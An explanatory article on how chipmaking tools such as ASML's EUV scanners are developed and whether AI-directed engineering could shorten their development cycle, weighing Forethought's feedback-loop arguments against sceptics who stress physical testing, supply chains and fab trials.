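# Could AI-directed engineering shorten the development of chipmaking tools?

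## What a chipmaking tool is and how one is developed

A chipmaking tool is a machine that carries out one step in the manufacture of microchips, such as coating a silicon wafer with a thin film, printing a pattern on it or cutting that pattern into the film. Toolmakers such as ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron develop these machines and sell them to chipmakers such as TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SK Hynix, which run them in factories called fabs. Developing a new machine, from the decision to start until its use in volume production, takes from a few years to more than two decades.

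Some writers on AI argue that automated researchers could sharply shorten this cycle through AI-directed engineering, in which AI systems do most of the design, analysis and planning while people or robots do the physical work. Others answer that prototypes, reliability tests and trials in fabs determine how long development takes, and that software cannot eliminate these steps. Judging between the two views requires some knowledge of how the machines work and what their developers do during the years of development.

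### How a fab makes one layer of a chip

Fabs build chips up in layers. According to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, each layer begins with deposition, in which a machine covers the wafer with a conducting, insulating or semiconducting film. Another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive material, the photoresist. Lithography projects the pattern onto the resist, and baking and developing turn the exposed resist into a stencil. Reactive gases then etch away the material that the stencil leaves open. Most modern etchers energise these gases into a plasma, a mix of ions and free electrons, inside a vacuum chamber. Some layers are also bombarded with ions to tune their electrical behaviour. The fab then strips off the remaining resist and starts on the next layer. A wafer can spend up to six months in the fab and pass through hundreds of such steps.

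Lithography determines how small the features on a chip can be. The Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest printable feature as k₁ × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the optics gather and focus, and k₁ depends on the rest of the process. Most layers still come from machines that use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres or more. The newest machines in production use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light of 13.5 nanometres. Standard EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33 and print features down to 13 nanometres, while the newer High-NA machines have an aperture of 0.55 and print features down to 8 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. In both cases k₁ works out to about 0.32, so the improvement comes almost entirely from the larger aperture.

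ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. Canon and Nikon compete with it in deep ultraviolet, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron are the main rivals in etching and deposition. There are also few buyers. Two customers accounted for 38% of ASML's sales in 2025, so only a handful of companies could try out a toolmaker's new kind of leading-edge machine.

### Inside an EUV scanner

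A scanner is a lithography machine that moves the pattern and the wafer past each other during exposure. In an EUV scanner, a generator shoots droplets of molten tin into a vacuum chamber at 70 metres per second. The droplets are about 30 micrometres wide, according to IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. ASML's scanners repeat this 50,000 times a second.

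A collector mirror, shaped like the inside of a headlight, gathers the light and sends it towards the scanner's optics. Every vaporised droplet scatters tin debris that would ruin the mirror, so gas flows over it and carries the tin away as a gaseous compound. With this protection, a collector typically lasts well over a year, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*.

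There are no lenses for EUV light, so the rest of the optics consists of mirrors too. Each mirror is coated with alternating nanometre-thin layers of molybdenum and silicon, whose weak reflections reinforce one another. Paul van Gerven, who writes for the same Dutch trade magazine, puts the theoretical limit for such a mirror at 74% reflection and the record at 70.3%. Ten reflections at 70% would leave less than 3% of the light. Because so much light is lost, the speed of the whole machine depends heavily on the power of the source.

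The mask, or reticle, is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer, and in an EUV machine it also reflects the light. The mask and the wafer sit on separate stages, which move in opposite directions while the light sweeps across a field of 26 by 33 millimetres. The stages then shift to the next field and repeat the movement, dozens of times per wafer. Sensors measure the position and height of the wafer, and robots pass wafers in and out through a load-lock, an airlock between the cleanroom and the vacuum.

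Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air, so the whole optical path has to be in a near-vacuum. Many materials give off gas in a vacuum, which limited what ASML's engineers could build with and changed how they had to handle and clean those materials. This account comes from Jos Benschop, who set up ASML's EUV programme in 1997 and is quoted in *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), the company's own account of the project.

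ASML designs and assembles the system, but about 80% of its bill of materials comes from outside suppliers. Carl Zeiss SMT is the sole supplier of the optics, and TRUMPF builds the lasers. Changing the design of one module therefore often means changing another company's product.

### What a machine must achieve

Throughput is the number of wafers a machine processes in an hour. ASML specifies 220 for its current standard EUV model, the NXE:3800E, and 175 for the High-NA EXE:5200B. Such a figure holds only for a given dose of light. Stoeldraijer (2009), of ASML, specified 60 wafers per hour for an early EUV model, the NXE:3100, assuming a resist that needed 10 millijoules per square centimetre. A less sensitive resist would have needed more light and slowed the machine down.

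Overlay is the error in how one layer lines up with the layer below. If it is too large, a wire misses the contact it should meet. Stoeldraijer's specification allowed 4.5 nanometres between layers printed on the same machine and 7 nanometres between layers printed on two different machines, since no two copies of a machine distort a pattern in quite the same way. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the tolerance today at around 3 nanometres in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. He adds that errors from the different moving parts accumulate, so each part's error usually has to stay below one nanometre. Etchers and deposition machines have no overlay of their own, and the comparable measure for them is evenness, meaning how little the etched depth or film thickness varies across a wafer.

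Defects are faults in the pattern that harm the finished chip. They are slow to count because inspectors have to find tiny errors among millions of printed shapes. Many show up only in electrical tests, after the wafer has gone through all its remaining steps. ASML claims that its newest electron-beam inspection machine can provide the same information up to a month and a half earlier, which gives an idea of how long engineers otherwise wait to learn whether a change has worked.

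Availability is the share of time in which a machine is able to work. Patel puts it at roughly 90% for EUV machines. It affects output as much as speed does. If the availability of a machine rated at 220 wafers per hour fell from 90% to 70%, the fab would lose as much output as if the machine had slowed to 171 wafers per hour. Work on reliability continues long after the first sale. In *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*, ASML's finance chief lists better availability of EUV machines already in customers' fabs among the main aims of the company's research spending in 2025.

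### From concept to volume production

Companies name the stages of development differently, and the boundaries between them are not sharp, but most large projects go through six. The development of EUV lithography illustrates each stage.

At the concept stage, the toolmaker tries to find out whether it is physically possible to build a machine that customers would buy. A small group of its researchers, often working with universities and institutes, compares approaches using calculations and published experiments. Besides EUV, for example, researchers had proposed electron beams and ion beams as successors to the lithography then in use. ASML chose EUV because it looked like the best way to keep shrinking transistors at an acceptable cost.

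Engineers next build feasibility rigs, which are test set-ups that isolate one risky part, such as a light source or a mirror, to learn whether it can perform at the required level at all. Suppliers and research institutes do much of this work. In 1998 ASML formed a consortium for it with Zeiss and the light-source supplier Oxford Instruments, and other companies and institutes, including Philips, also took part.

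The first full prototype tests whether all the parts work together as one machine. The toolmaker's own engineers lead this stage because faults tend to arise in how the modules interact. In 2001, ASML assigned a small team to build an EUV prototype. At its peak, the project involved some 250 researchers, engineers and project managers at ASML and its partners, according to DSPE (2006), the Dutch society for precision engineering, and the machine produced its first high-quality images in January 2006.

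An evaluation machine goes to a user outside the company, who finds out what it can do in a real chipmaking process and what goes wrong. The first users can be research centres rather than chipmakers. ASML shipped its two EUV prototypes to imec in Belgium and Albany NanoTech in New York State, and ASML (2006) called the machines research systems. The machines kept changing after delivery, and ASML (2008) reported that their throughput had risen tenfold since installation. Intel was the first outside user of a High-NA machine, receiving an EXE:5000 as a development platform in December 2023.

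In pilot production, a chipmaker tries to make small numbers of sellable chips with the new machine. It needs to find out whether the whole process, including the masks, resist and chip-design software as well as the scanner, yields enough good chips at an acceptable cost. The chipmaker's process engineers now do much of the work, and the toolmaker's effort grows too. In slides from shortly before the first pre-production EUV machine shipped in 2010, ASML counted about 1,000 people working on that machine, four times as many as on the prototype. This stage includes qualification, the trials by which a chipmaker satisfies itself that it can use a machine for production. By the end of 2025, customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High-NA machines. One EXE:5200B running at its rated speed could process that many in a little over three months, so these runs were far more for learning than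 for output. ASML expects the High-NA platform to begin supporting volume production in 2027, two years later than it expected in 2022.

In volume production, many copies of the machine run day and night. The remaining question is whether every copy can keep meeting its specifications for months at a cost the chipmaker can bear. The fab's staff operate the machines, and the toolmaker's field engineers maintain, repair and upgrade them. ASML employs around 10,000 people in customer support.

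The parts of a single machine can be at different stages of development. In 2008, the research centres were testing full EUV prototypes that still made their light with an electrical discharge. ASML planned to use a laser-driven source in its production machines, but it had only just got the first prototype of that source running.

### Developing a machine, building another one, building a fab

People discussing chip supply can easily confuse the time it takes to develop a new type of machine with the time it takes to build another copy or the fab that will house it.

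Developing a new type of tool takes longest. EUV took 22 years from the start of ASML's programme in 1997 to the first product with EUV-made chips, a Samsung phone, in 2019, or 18 years from the 2001 decision to build a prototype. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says High-NA took almost ten years of work up to the release of the first EXE:5200B in full specification, with volume production still to come. New versions of an existing machine appear faster. ASML shipped successive generations of EUV machine in 2010, 2013 and 2015. But toolmakers develop several versions at once, so the gap between two shipments can be much shorter than the development cycle of either machine.

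Assembling another copy of a finished design takes months and uses parts from hundreds of suppliers, as The Decoder's *The company with a monopoly on AI's most critical machine* (2026) describes. ASML then takes the machine apart, ships it and rebuilds it at the customer's site. Rebuilding an EXE:5200B takes 250 engineers six months, according to Intel. Most of the orders ASML booked in the last quarter of 2025 are for delivery in 2027, according to Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings*, partly because customers' cleanrooms have to be ready first.

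A fab takes two to three years to build, by Patel's estimate, against less than a year for a data centre.

The dispute over AI-directed engineering is about the first of these durations, the time it takes to develop new types and major new versions of tools. That time matters to AI itself because it affects the supply of chips. Patel estimates that making the chips for one gigawatt of AI data centres takes about two million EUV exposures, which would keep three and a half machines busy for a year. He expects ASML's yearly output to grow from about 70 machines to a little over 100 by 2030, so he thinks EUV machines will become the tightest limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029. However, he assumes a rough figure of 75 wafers per hour for each machine. At the specified 220, a gigawatt would need little more than one machine, so the limit may be looser than he suggests.

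The NXE:3800E exposes 37% more wafers per hour than its predecessor, the NXE:3600D. That gain per machine is about as large as the planned growth in ASML's production for 2026, when it intends to build 36% more standard EUV machines than in 2025. If AI-directed engineering brought out the next such version two years early, fabs could expose more wafers even if ASML built no extra machines, provided the rest of their production lines could keep up.

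## The case that AI could shorten tool development several-fold

The fullest version of this case comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its researchers are interested in chipmaking tools mainly because they want to know whether AI could speed up its own improvement by improving the chips it runs on. They argue that AI systems could eventually do all the thinking that goes into chip technology, and that progress would speed up because far more thinking would be available. They do not estimate how much this would shorten a tool's development cycle. Their argument implies a several-fold reduction only if thinking, and waiting for people to think, take up most of the cycle.

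### The chip technology feedback loop

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could improve itself. In the software loop, AI systems find better ways to train and run AI. In the chip technology loop, they improve the quality of chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more fabs and more chips. Tool development falls under the chip technology loop. The paper's central example of that loop is AI taking over all the cognitive work of the research departments at NVIDIA, TSMC, ASML and other semiconductor companies. People could continue to do the physical work. The improved chips would run more and better AI researchers, which would improve the chips further.

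Whether such a loop would speed up over time depends on the returns to research. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) measures these returns with r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input is the total effort over the years, so 200 people working for one year count the same as 100 people working for two.

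Suppose 200 units of research have so far produced 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output goes back into research. Research then grows by 2 units, or 1%. Once research has doubled to 400 units, it needs 40 units of output to keep growing at 1%. If r is exactly 1, output has doubled to 40 and growth stays constant. If r is higher, output has more than doubled, so growth speeds up.

For chips, the researchers measure output in FLOP per dollar, the number of calculations that a dollar buys. They draw on earlier work by Davidson, which suggests that r has recently been about 5, meaning that each doubling of cumulative hardware research has come with five doublings of FLOP per dollar, a 32-fold gain. This estimate of r covers all the inputs to hardware research, but AI would replace only the thinking, which the researchers assume makes up 60% of the inputs. That lowers r to about 3.

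They then double it to about 6, because better chips make it possible both to train more capable AI researchers and to run more of them. Next they lower it to about 4 because the easiest discoveries come first, and lower it again in deference to experts who believe that current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. They judge that r would remain "comfortably above 1" and put the probability that the chip technology loop would accelerate on its own at roughly 65%. This estimate leaves out regulation and other human obstacles. The researchers call their paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

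Research can get harder even when r is high. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan et al., 2026) lists computer hardware among the fields where the same rate of progress has required substantially more research labour over time. With an r of 5, chips improve at a steady rate only if cumulative research doubles once for every five doublings in FLOP per dollar. Forethought claims that AI could supply this growing amount of research faster than companies can hire people.

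The 65% is a limited claim about tools because FLOP per dollar also depends on chip design and manufacturing processes. The loop could therefore accelerate for some time through better chip designs printed on existing scanners. The step from 5 to 3 also assumes that extra thinking contributes in proportion to its share of the inputs even if the number of experiments stays the same. Whether that holds depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments.

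### How long one turn of the loop takes

r does not determine how long one pass around the loop takes. Forethought estimates that training a new leading AI model takes about three months, which is the main delay in the software loop. In the chip technology loop, fabs take months to integrate the new technology and then "many months" to print a stock of new chips. The chip production loop requires new fabs, which take years to build.

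These delays are too short for a new lithography machine. In an appendix, Forethought acknowledges that ASML's research has a much slower turnaround than chip design. A fab can often start printing a new NVIDIA design straight away, whereas an improved EUV machine has to be built and installed first. A reader of the online paper objected that improvements from ASML presumably take longer than months because they often require new fabs. A co-author agreed but gave no other figure. Another reader, commenting on Forethought's podcast post *When will AI transform the physical world?*, wrote that tooling and supply chains have always held manufacturing back more than design work has. Neither reader gave data, but ASML's record supports the first objection, since High-NA took almost ten years to reach a first full-specification machine.

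Forethought gives two reasons why slow steps like these need not limit the speed of the whole loop. One is that the slowest steps often contribute little to progress. This reason is weak for tools, because Forethought counts ASML's research, along with chip design, among the larger drivers of chip technology. The only slow step it treats as minor is basic materials science.

The case for faster tool development rests on the claim that AI would automate the fast steps first and that the resulting progress would then shorten the slow ones. In Forethought's "rapid" scenario, software improvements alone make AI far more capable within months, and the improved AI then cuts the delays in chip technology and chip production before the software gains run out. Forethought also finds it fairly plausible that software progress would stall early, in which case hardware progress would start slowly and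 speed up later.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which Forethought published in August 2026, discusses a model that Solomonoff proposed in 1985, in which development time itself shrinks. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI takes over the research that produces each doubling. The first doubling makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next one takes them a year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings would fit within four years of the start. The model assumes that faster computers can speed up all the work in each cycle. If six months of each cycle were physical work that they could not speed up, no cycle would take less than six months.

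*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines a feedback loop's generation time as the time it takes to go round the loop. This ranges from seconds, for AI that improves its own software scaffolding, to decades, for designing a successor to EUV lithography. According to the paper, AI might shorten any of these times by a substantial factor, but each would probably reach a floor, because every improvement takes some minimum amount of time. The paper also describes practical limits on how quickly chipmakers can produce a new generation of faster chips, especially one that needs a novel method.

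Forethought concedes that AI will probably master chip technology later than software. The work relies on specialised knowledge that passes from master to apprentice, mostly outside the AI companies, so data for training AI on it is harder to get. The tasks are also more varied, and it is difficult to give an AI system automatic feedback because hardware experiments have to take place in the physical world. Forethought presents these as reasons why automation would start late. The need for physical experiments would remain after automation, since even an AI system that is excellent at designing light sources would have to wait for someone to build and test one.

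### How more thinking could save calendar time

None of these papers traces the development of a single machine. The argument is easier to assess for a specific tool such as an EUV scanner, where extra thinking could save time in several ways.

The simplest way AI could shorten development is by working longer hours. An analysis that takes an engineer twelve 40-hour weeks, or 480 hours, would take an AI system less than three weeks if it worked at the same speed without stopping. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) also point out in *The Industrial Explosion* that once a company has trained a powerful AI system, it can run millions of copies in parallel. But parallel work shortens a task only if the task can be split up, and test rigs that already run overnight would gain nothing from longer hours.

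Development also slows when work waits to pass from one team or company to another. If ASML's engineers want a different laser pulse, for example, TRUMPF may have to alter the laser, and both companies have to agree on a specification before either can go ahead. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to coordinate large numbers of people on complicated projects by tracking their work in real time and adjusting the plans to match. On the day someone proposed a change, an AI system with access to both companies' designs could work out how it would affect every module. The companies would have to give the system some of their most closely guarded information, though, and the new laser parts would take as long to make as before.

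AI systems could also examine far more designs before anyone builds one. They would set up the simulations, read the results and choose the next design to try, with surrogate models (fast machine-learned approximations of slow simulations) doing some of the calculations. Similar speedups are already being reported in a neighbouring field. *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's cuLitho software makes the calculations for lithography masks more than 50 times faster end to end, with AI surrogates replacing some of the slowest steps. In tests on silicon at imec, the resulting masks improved the process window (the range of exposure conditions under which a pattern still prints correctly) by 35% over conventional methods and reduced the error in where the pattern's edges landed by 19%.

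That work improved the masks that go into a scanner and did not involve designing a new machine. Engineers have good models of how light forms an image to use in mask calculations. A wider search saves years of tool development only if the simulations are accurate enough to rule out bad designs. If engineers could have shown by calculation that a laser-driven source was better than an electrical discharge, ASML might have used a laser-driven source in its EUV prototypes from the start.

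Once a machine has been built, the thinking that most often delays it is probably fault diagnosis. When the modules of a prototype interact badly, engineers have to go through sensor logs, suggest causes and rule them out one at a time while the machine stands idle. An AI system could compare each new fault with all the earlier ones on any machine it had data from, and suggest the most likely causes within minutes. Someone would still have to open the vacuum chamber, replace the part and pump the chamber down again.

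AI could also plan tests better. It could use one run of wafers to address several questions, choose the run that would best separate the competing explanations, and prepare follow-up designs for each possible result, so that the next test could start as soon as the measurements came in. Preparing designs in advance could save a good deal of time in a fab, where engineers can wait months for electrical tests. It is less clear how many tests better choices would eliminate.

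These savings shorten development only if they fall on the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that sets a project's minimum length. Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, models the same issue for research in general. In his model, the effect of AI depends on what share of the research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. In toolmaking, the physical steps on the critical path would cap the gain, however much AI sped up the thinking.

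### AI-directed physical work

Davidson and Hadshar think AI could make physical work more productive too, even before capable robots arrive. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, such as those in their phones, and an AI system would watch them work and advise them in real time. It would also use the data to help reorganise whole factories. The researchers call this phase "AI-directed human labour" and expect it to increase physical output about tenfold.

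They reach that figure by multiplying three rough estimates. The first is that better guidance would make the average worker about twice as productive. American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and studies of mostly manual jobs suggest that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The second is that better planning would make firms about three times as productive, since the top firms are already about three times as productive as the average. The third is that the number of manual workers would double as people left office jobs that AI had taken over. The product is 12, which the researchers round to 10. They describe this as a rough research note, as they do the paper on acceleration.

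The tenfold figure measures economic output, not how much faster anyone could develop a new machine. Doubling the workforce would help build more copies of a tool, but new recruits could do little to get a prototype scanner working. The threefold gain for firms assumes a firm of average productivity, and a toolmaker that already leads its market probably has less room to improve.

The other complication is that higher productivity may not shorten a job by the same factor. If better workers and better planning made the engineers who rebuild an EXE:5200B at a customer's site six times as productive, the job would take one month instead of six only if they could compress every part of it. Steps that must happen in sequence, or that involve waiting for a vacuum or a measurement, would not shrink in proportion. Even so, the estimate suggests that AI could speed up some physical steps, so a critic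 cannot assume that all physical work would take as long as it does today.

### What the 2026 growth model assumes

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, put the feedback argument into an economic model with several research sectors. Automating research can offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas because advances in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research.

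In this picture, a growing economy can afford more laboratories, prototypes and test machines, so physical inputs can keep up as the amount of thinking multiplies. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, the economists find that fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. A singularity is the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite, so some limit that the model leaves out would have to slow growth before then. They also find that the result holds despite bottlenecks, as long as tasks are automated fast enough.

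This is a serious answer to the objection that physical inputs will always be scarce, but it is weaker evidence about tool development. Most of the automation in the simulation is in software, so growth there could be rapid even if new scanners arrived no sooner. The condition about bottlenecks is also harder to meet in toolmaking than in software, because much of the remaining work is physical and would eventually need robots.

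Some delays also depend on how long a single step takes. Buying a second test rig allows twice as many experiments, but each one takes just as long. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes a related criticism of models that treat feedback as continuous. It shows mathematically that if each turn of the loop has a minimum duration, growth can still be faster than exponential but cannot reach a singularity. Such a loop could still deliver much better tools in each cycle, even if the cycles stopped getting shorter.

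### How much engineering AI systems can do in late 2026

The argument concerns AI that can do all the cognitive work in chip research. Current systems are well short of that, but they are improving quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put this at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

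Sixteen hours is two working days, whereas the EUV prototype took a large team several years. METR's tasks are also professional work done on a computer, so even a perfect score would not show that a system could design a light source or diagnose a contaminated mirror.

Chip design offers an example closer to the industry. *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes the AI Hardware Design League, a training programme in which participants used language models to design chips. Conventional design software checked each attempt, and the results were used in the next round. The programme produced eleven designs, and according to the paper, two selected designs passed the final pre-manufacturing checks for SKY130, an older, openly available manufacturing process.

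These were small designs with people closely involved, so they provide little evidence of what AI could do on its own at a company like NVIDIA. But they show why chip design is a more promising place to start than toolmaking. Design software can detect within minutes or hours that a circuit breaks a rule, and a language model can then try again. Scanner designers have no equivalent program to check whether the finished machine will work, and they get much of that feedback only by building one.

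## The case that physical work sets the pace

Sceptics can accept Forethought's premise that AI could one day do all the thinking in chip research, and still argue that thinking takes up too little of the time for this to shorten development much. Engineers also have to make parts, assemble them, run the machine and wait for results, and thinking faster doesn't shorten that wait.

John Coleman, an engineer who develops and deploys AI models at a Samsung fab in the United States, makes this case in detail in *John Coleman's Shortform*, his page on the discussion forum LessWrong. He estimates that if AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed, chip manufacturing would grow 20 to 30% faster over the next two to three years. Total capacity would grow by 8.4 to 9.1% a year instead of the 7% he assumes, and capacity for advanced chips would grow by 16.8 to 18.2% a year instead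 of the 14% expected by the industry association SEMI. Coleman thinks that even capable humanoid robots would not push growth above these ranges.

Over three years, these rates would give the world 4 to 6% more total capacity than the current trend, and 8 to 11% more capacity for advanced chips.

Coleman reaches this low figure despite generous assumptions about AI. He supposes that the work of process, equipment and yield engineers might go 100 to 1,000 times faster, so that office work would no longer cause delays and only physical delays would remain.

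### What would still take time

Coleman works on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that function. To raise it, engineers run wafers through thousands of process steps, look for the causes of failures, adjust the settings and run more wafers. A single run can take months, and leading-edge fabs have historically needed one to two years of such runs. AI could identify the likely cause of a defect much sooner, but engineers would still need another run to learn whether the fix worked.

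Coleman doubts that simulation offers a way around this, mainly because the steps affect one another in ways that nobody fully understands. A defect at step 350 might come from a changed setting at step 50, contamination, a drifting machine, uneven material or a combination of these. Sometimes the fab's sensors don't record the signal that would identify the cause, so better analysis of their data would not reveal it.

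Other failures appear only in volume production. Coleman's example is a pattern that prints perfectly on test wafers but fails when the fab runs 1,000 wafers a day. A fault that strikes one wafer in 10,000 has about a 1% chance of appearing in a trial of 100 wafers, but at 1,000 wafers a day it appears about once every ten days. Engineers who have never seen the fault may not know to include it in a simulation.

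Coleman also argues that, to his knowledge, current physics models cannot fully simulate quantum effects in the smallest chips. This reason is weaker than the others, because engineers can fit a model to measurements without deriving everything from quantum physics, and the model only has to be accurate enough for the decision at hand.

Some delays come from chemistry and wear. Concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength. New equipment goes through burn-in, weeks or months of running to expose faults that develop with time. Coleman expects AI to help plan around these waits but not to shorten them. He puts fab construction at 18 to 38 months, depending on the country, and thinks AI could save three to six of those months through better scheduling and coordination.

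Supplying the equipment adds further delay. Coleman estimates that an EUV machine takes four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine months including installation in the fab, which matches his own experience. Suppliers also need time to grind the optics, and ASML needs time to test and calibrate the finished system.

He thinks robots would help a fab little because the most advanced fabs have already automated everything except maintenance and repair. He guesses that perfectly reliable robots might add less than 1% to output by reducing scrap and improving yield. Fab operators would also want months of evidence before trusting a robot with a $300 million machine, since a robot that confused two similar seals could cause enormous losses. He does not see the shortage of technicians as a lasting obstacle, because training takes eight weeks to two years and AI could improve it.

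This reasoning about robots does not apply well to toolmakers. Repair is a small part of what happens in a working fab, but engineers who develop a prototype spend much of their time taking it apart, replacing components and putting it back together. Robots that could do this day and night might save a toolmaker more time than they would save a fab.

### From fab output to tool development

Coleman calls the 20 to 30% "ultimately a guess", based on his experience and his reading about how fast fabs have expanded. He does not calculate it from the delays he lists, so a reader cannot tell how much each delay contributes. He is 70 to 80% confident in his analysis of the bottlenecks and much less sure of his assumptions about AI. He also points out that companies keep much of the relevant data secret.

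Coleman wrote the post with heavy use of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. He reviewed every line, but at least one error remains. He gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines per quarter in some places and about 65 per year in others. The yearly figure is close to Patel's estimate of about 70. The quarterly figure would mean about 260 a year, more than the 200 a year that Coleman says would change his mind.

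The estimate also covers too short a period to reveal much about new tools. Fabs take so long to build that most of the capacity added in that time would come from fabs already under construction when the AI arrived. Their owners would already have ordered many of the machines. A scanner designed with AI's help would have little effect on output within three years, even if AI had halved its development time.

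Coleman estimates how much fabs produce, which is part of Forethought's chip production loop. He sets aside progress in hardware design as a separate route to better AI, and he does not estimate how long a new type of machine would take to develop.

His reasons are more useful here than his number. A toolmaker's engineers work much as yield engineers do. They run the machine, study the results, change something and run it again. Machines, like chips, also have faults that depend on time or volume.

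Suppose AI makes thinking ten times faster while the physical steps take as long as before. If thinking makes up a share s of the critical path, the project takes (1 − s) + s/10 of its original time. A ten-year project whose critical path is half thinking would take five and a half years, and would still take five years if the thinking took no time at all. For tenfold faster thinking to cut the ten years to two and a half, thinking would have to make up five-sixths of the critical path.

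Neither Coleman nor Forethought measures s for a real machine. The formula also assumes that the number and length of the physical steps stay the same. Proponents dispute this because they expect AI to make physical work more productive and to plan tests so that engineers need fewer of them.

Coleman lists five developments that would change his mind:

- AI accurately predicts yield without physical wafer runs.
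- ASML expands from about 65 to more than 200 EUV machines a year within two years.
- AI finds a way to bring concrete to full strength in hours without weakening the structure.
- AI discovers a way of printing chip patterns that makes EUV unnecessary and that companies can quickly manufacture at scale.
- Someone finds past cases, perhaps in aerospace or pharmaceuticals, in which automation removed the need for trial and error in a complex physical system.

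The faster growth in ASML's output would suggest that the obstacles to production are mostly organisational, as Coleman notes, but it would not show that a new machine could be designed sooner. Faster concrete would matter for building fabs but hardly at all for developing scanners. A replacement for EUV would be strong evidence, but its developers would first have to complete the kind of development cycle whose length is in dispute.

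Of Coleman's conditions, accurate simulation and historical precedents are the most directly relevant to chipmaking tools. Both are hard to meet because he asks whether physical trials could disappear altogether. A toolmaker could save years by eliminating half its test runs and still not meet his conditions.

### Why ASML cannot quickly build more machines

Patel, whose forecast of ASML's output appears earlier, makes a different argument about physical limits. He says ASML could not deliver several hundred EUV machines a year by 2030 just by doubling or tripling its investment.

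Each main part of an EUV machine has its own complex supply chain. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary, makes the light source in San Diego. The reticle stage comes from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and optics come from Europe. Patel counts more than ten thousand companies that contribute to the machine, including the suppliers' own suppliers.

The optics are one reason production grows slowly. Patel thinks each machine needs about 18 of Zeiss's multilayer mirrors, so 70 machines a year would need about 1,260 and 100 would need about 1,800. These quantities are too small for mass production, and a flaw in the coating or the curvature can make a mirror useless. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, all of them highly specialised, and he does not think Zeiss could train many more quickly.

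The other main reason is that the suppliers do not expect enough demand to justify a larger expansion. They have lived through earlier booms and busts in the chip industry. According to Patel, AI companies know how much computing they want, Nvidia plans for somewhat less, and companies further down the supply chain plan for even less. Suppliers think they are expanding quickly by preparing for 100 machines a year, but Patel thinks AI companies' plans would require a couple of hundred.

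This reluctance affects only production, and it is not a physical limit. Large advance orders might overcome it, whether or not AI did any engineering. The shortage of specialists probably affects development too, because a new type of scanner often needs new mirrors and Zeiss has few people who could make the first set. Engineers also spend months rebuilding each machine at the customer's site, which delays every copy that ASML sells. It delays development as well, because trials of a new model cannot begin until its first copy is rebuilt.

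Patel expects China to have its own working EUV machines by 2030 but not to manufacture many of them. He bases this on ASML's experience. ASML had EUV working to some extent in the early 2010s, but the machines were not accurate or reliable enough for volume manufacturing. ASML needed another five to seven years to reach mass production in a fab, a period Patel calls "production hell".

After ASML showed that EUV could print patterns, the machine still needed years of further work. This is stronger evidence for the sceptics than the slow expansion of ASML's output. However, Patel does not divide those years between physical work, waiting and thinking. Engineers must have spent part of the time working out why the machines failed, and AI might speed up that part.

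Patel's figures also suggest that a better machine would take time to affect chip supply even if it arrived early. He estimates that chipmakers have 250 to 300 EUV machines today and will have about 700 by the end of the decade. If all of the roughly 100 machines ASML shipped in one year were a new version that worked 37% faster, matching the NXE:3800E's gain over its predecessor, they would raise the total exposure capacity of those 700 machines by about 5%. The effect would be larger if ASML could also fit the improvement to machines already in use, and Patel says some upgrades of this kind are possible.

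### The wider argument about slow experiments

Some sceptics expect AI to change the physical world slowly in general. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes the main passages and replies to them. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very rapidly.

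Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games in hours by playing against itself, which was cheap and safe. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop. Better software let developers test the cars in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. This took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of testing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever developers cannot easily simulate a task and mistakes are costly.

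Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where it affects important decisions. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and most still used decades-old statistical techniques. They attribute this largely to safety, because testers cannot easily anticipate how a complicated model will behave in use. A tool for predicting sepsis, for example, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. In a later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they maintain that their thesis would hold even if AI improved itself, since many of the limits lie outside the AI systems.

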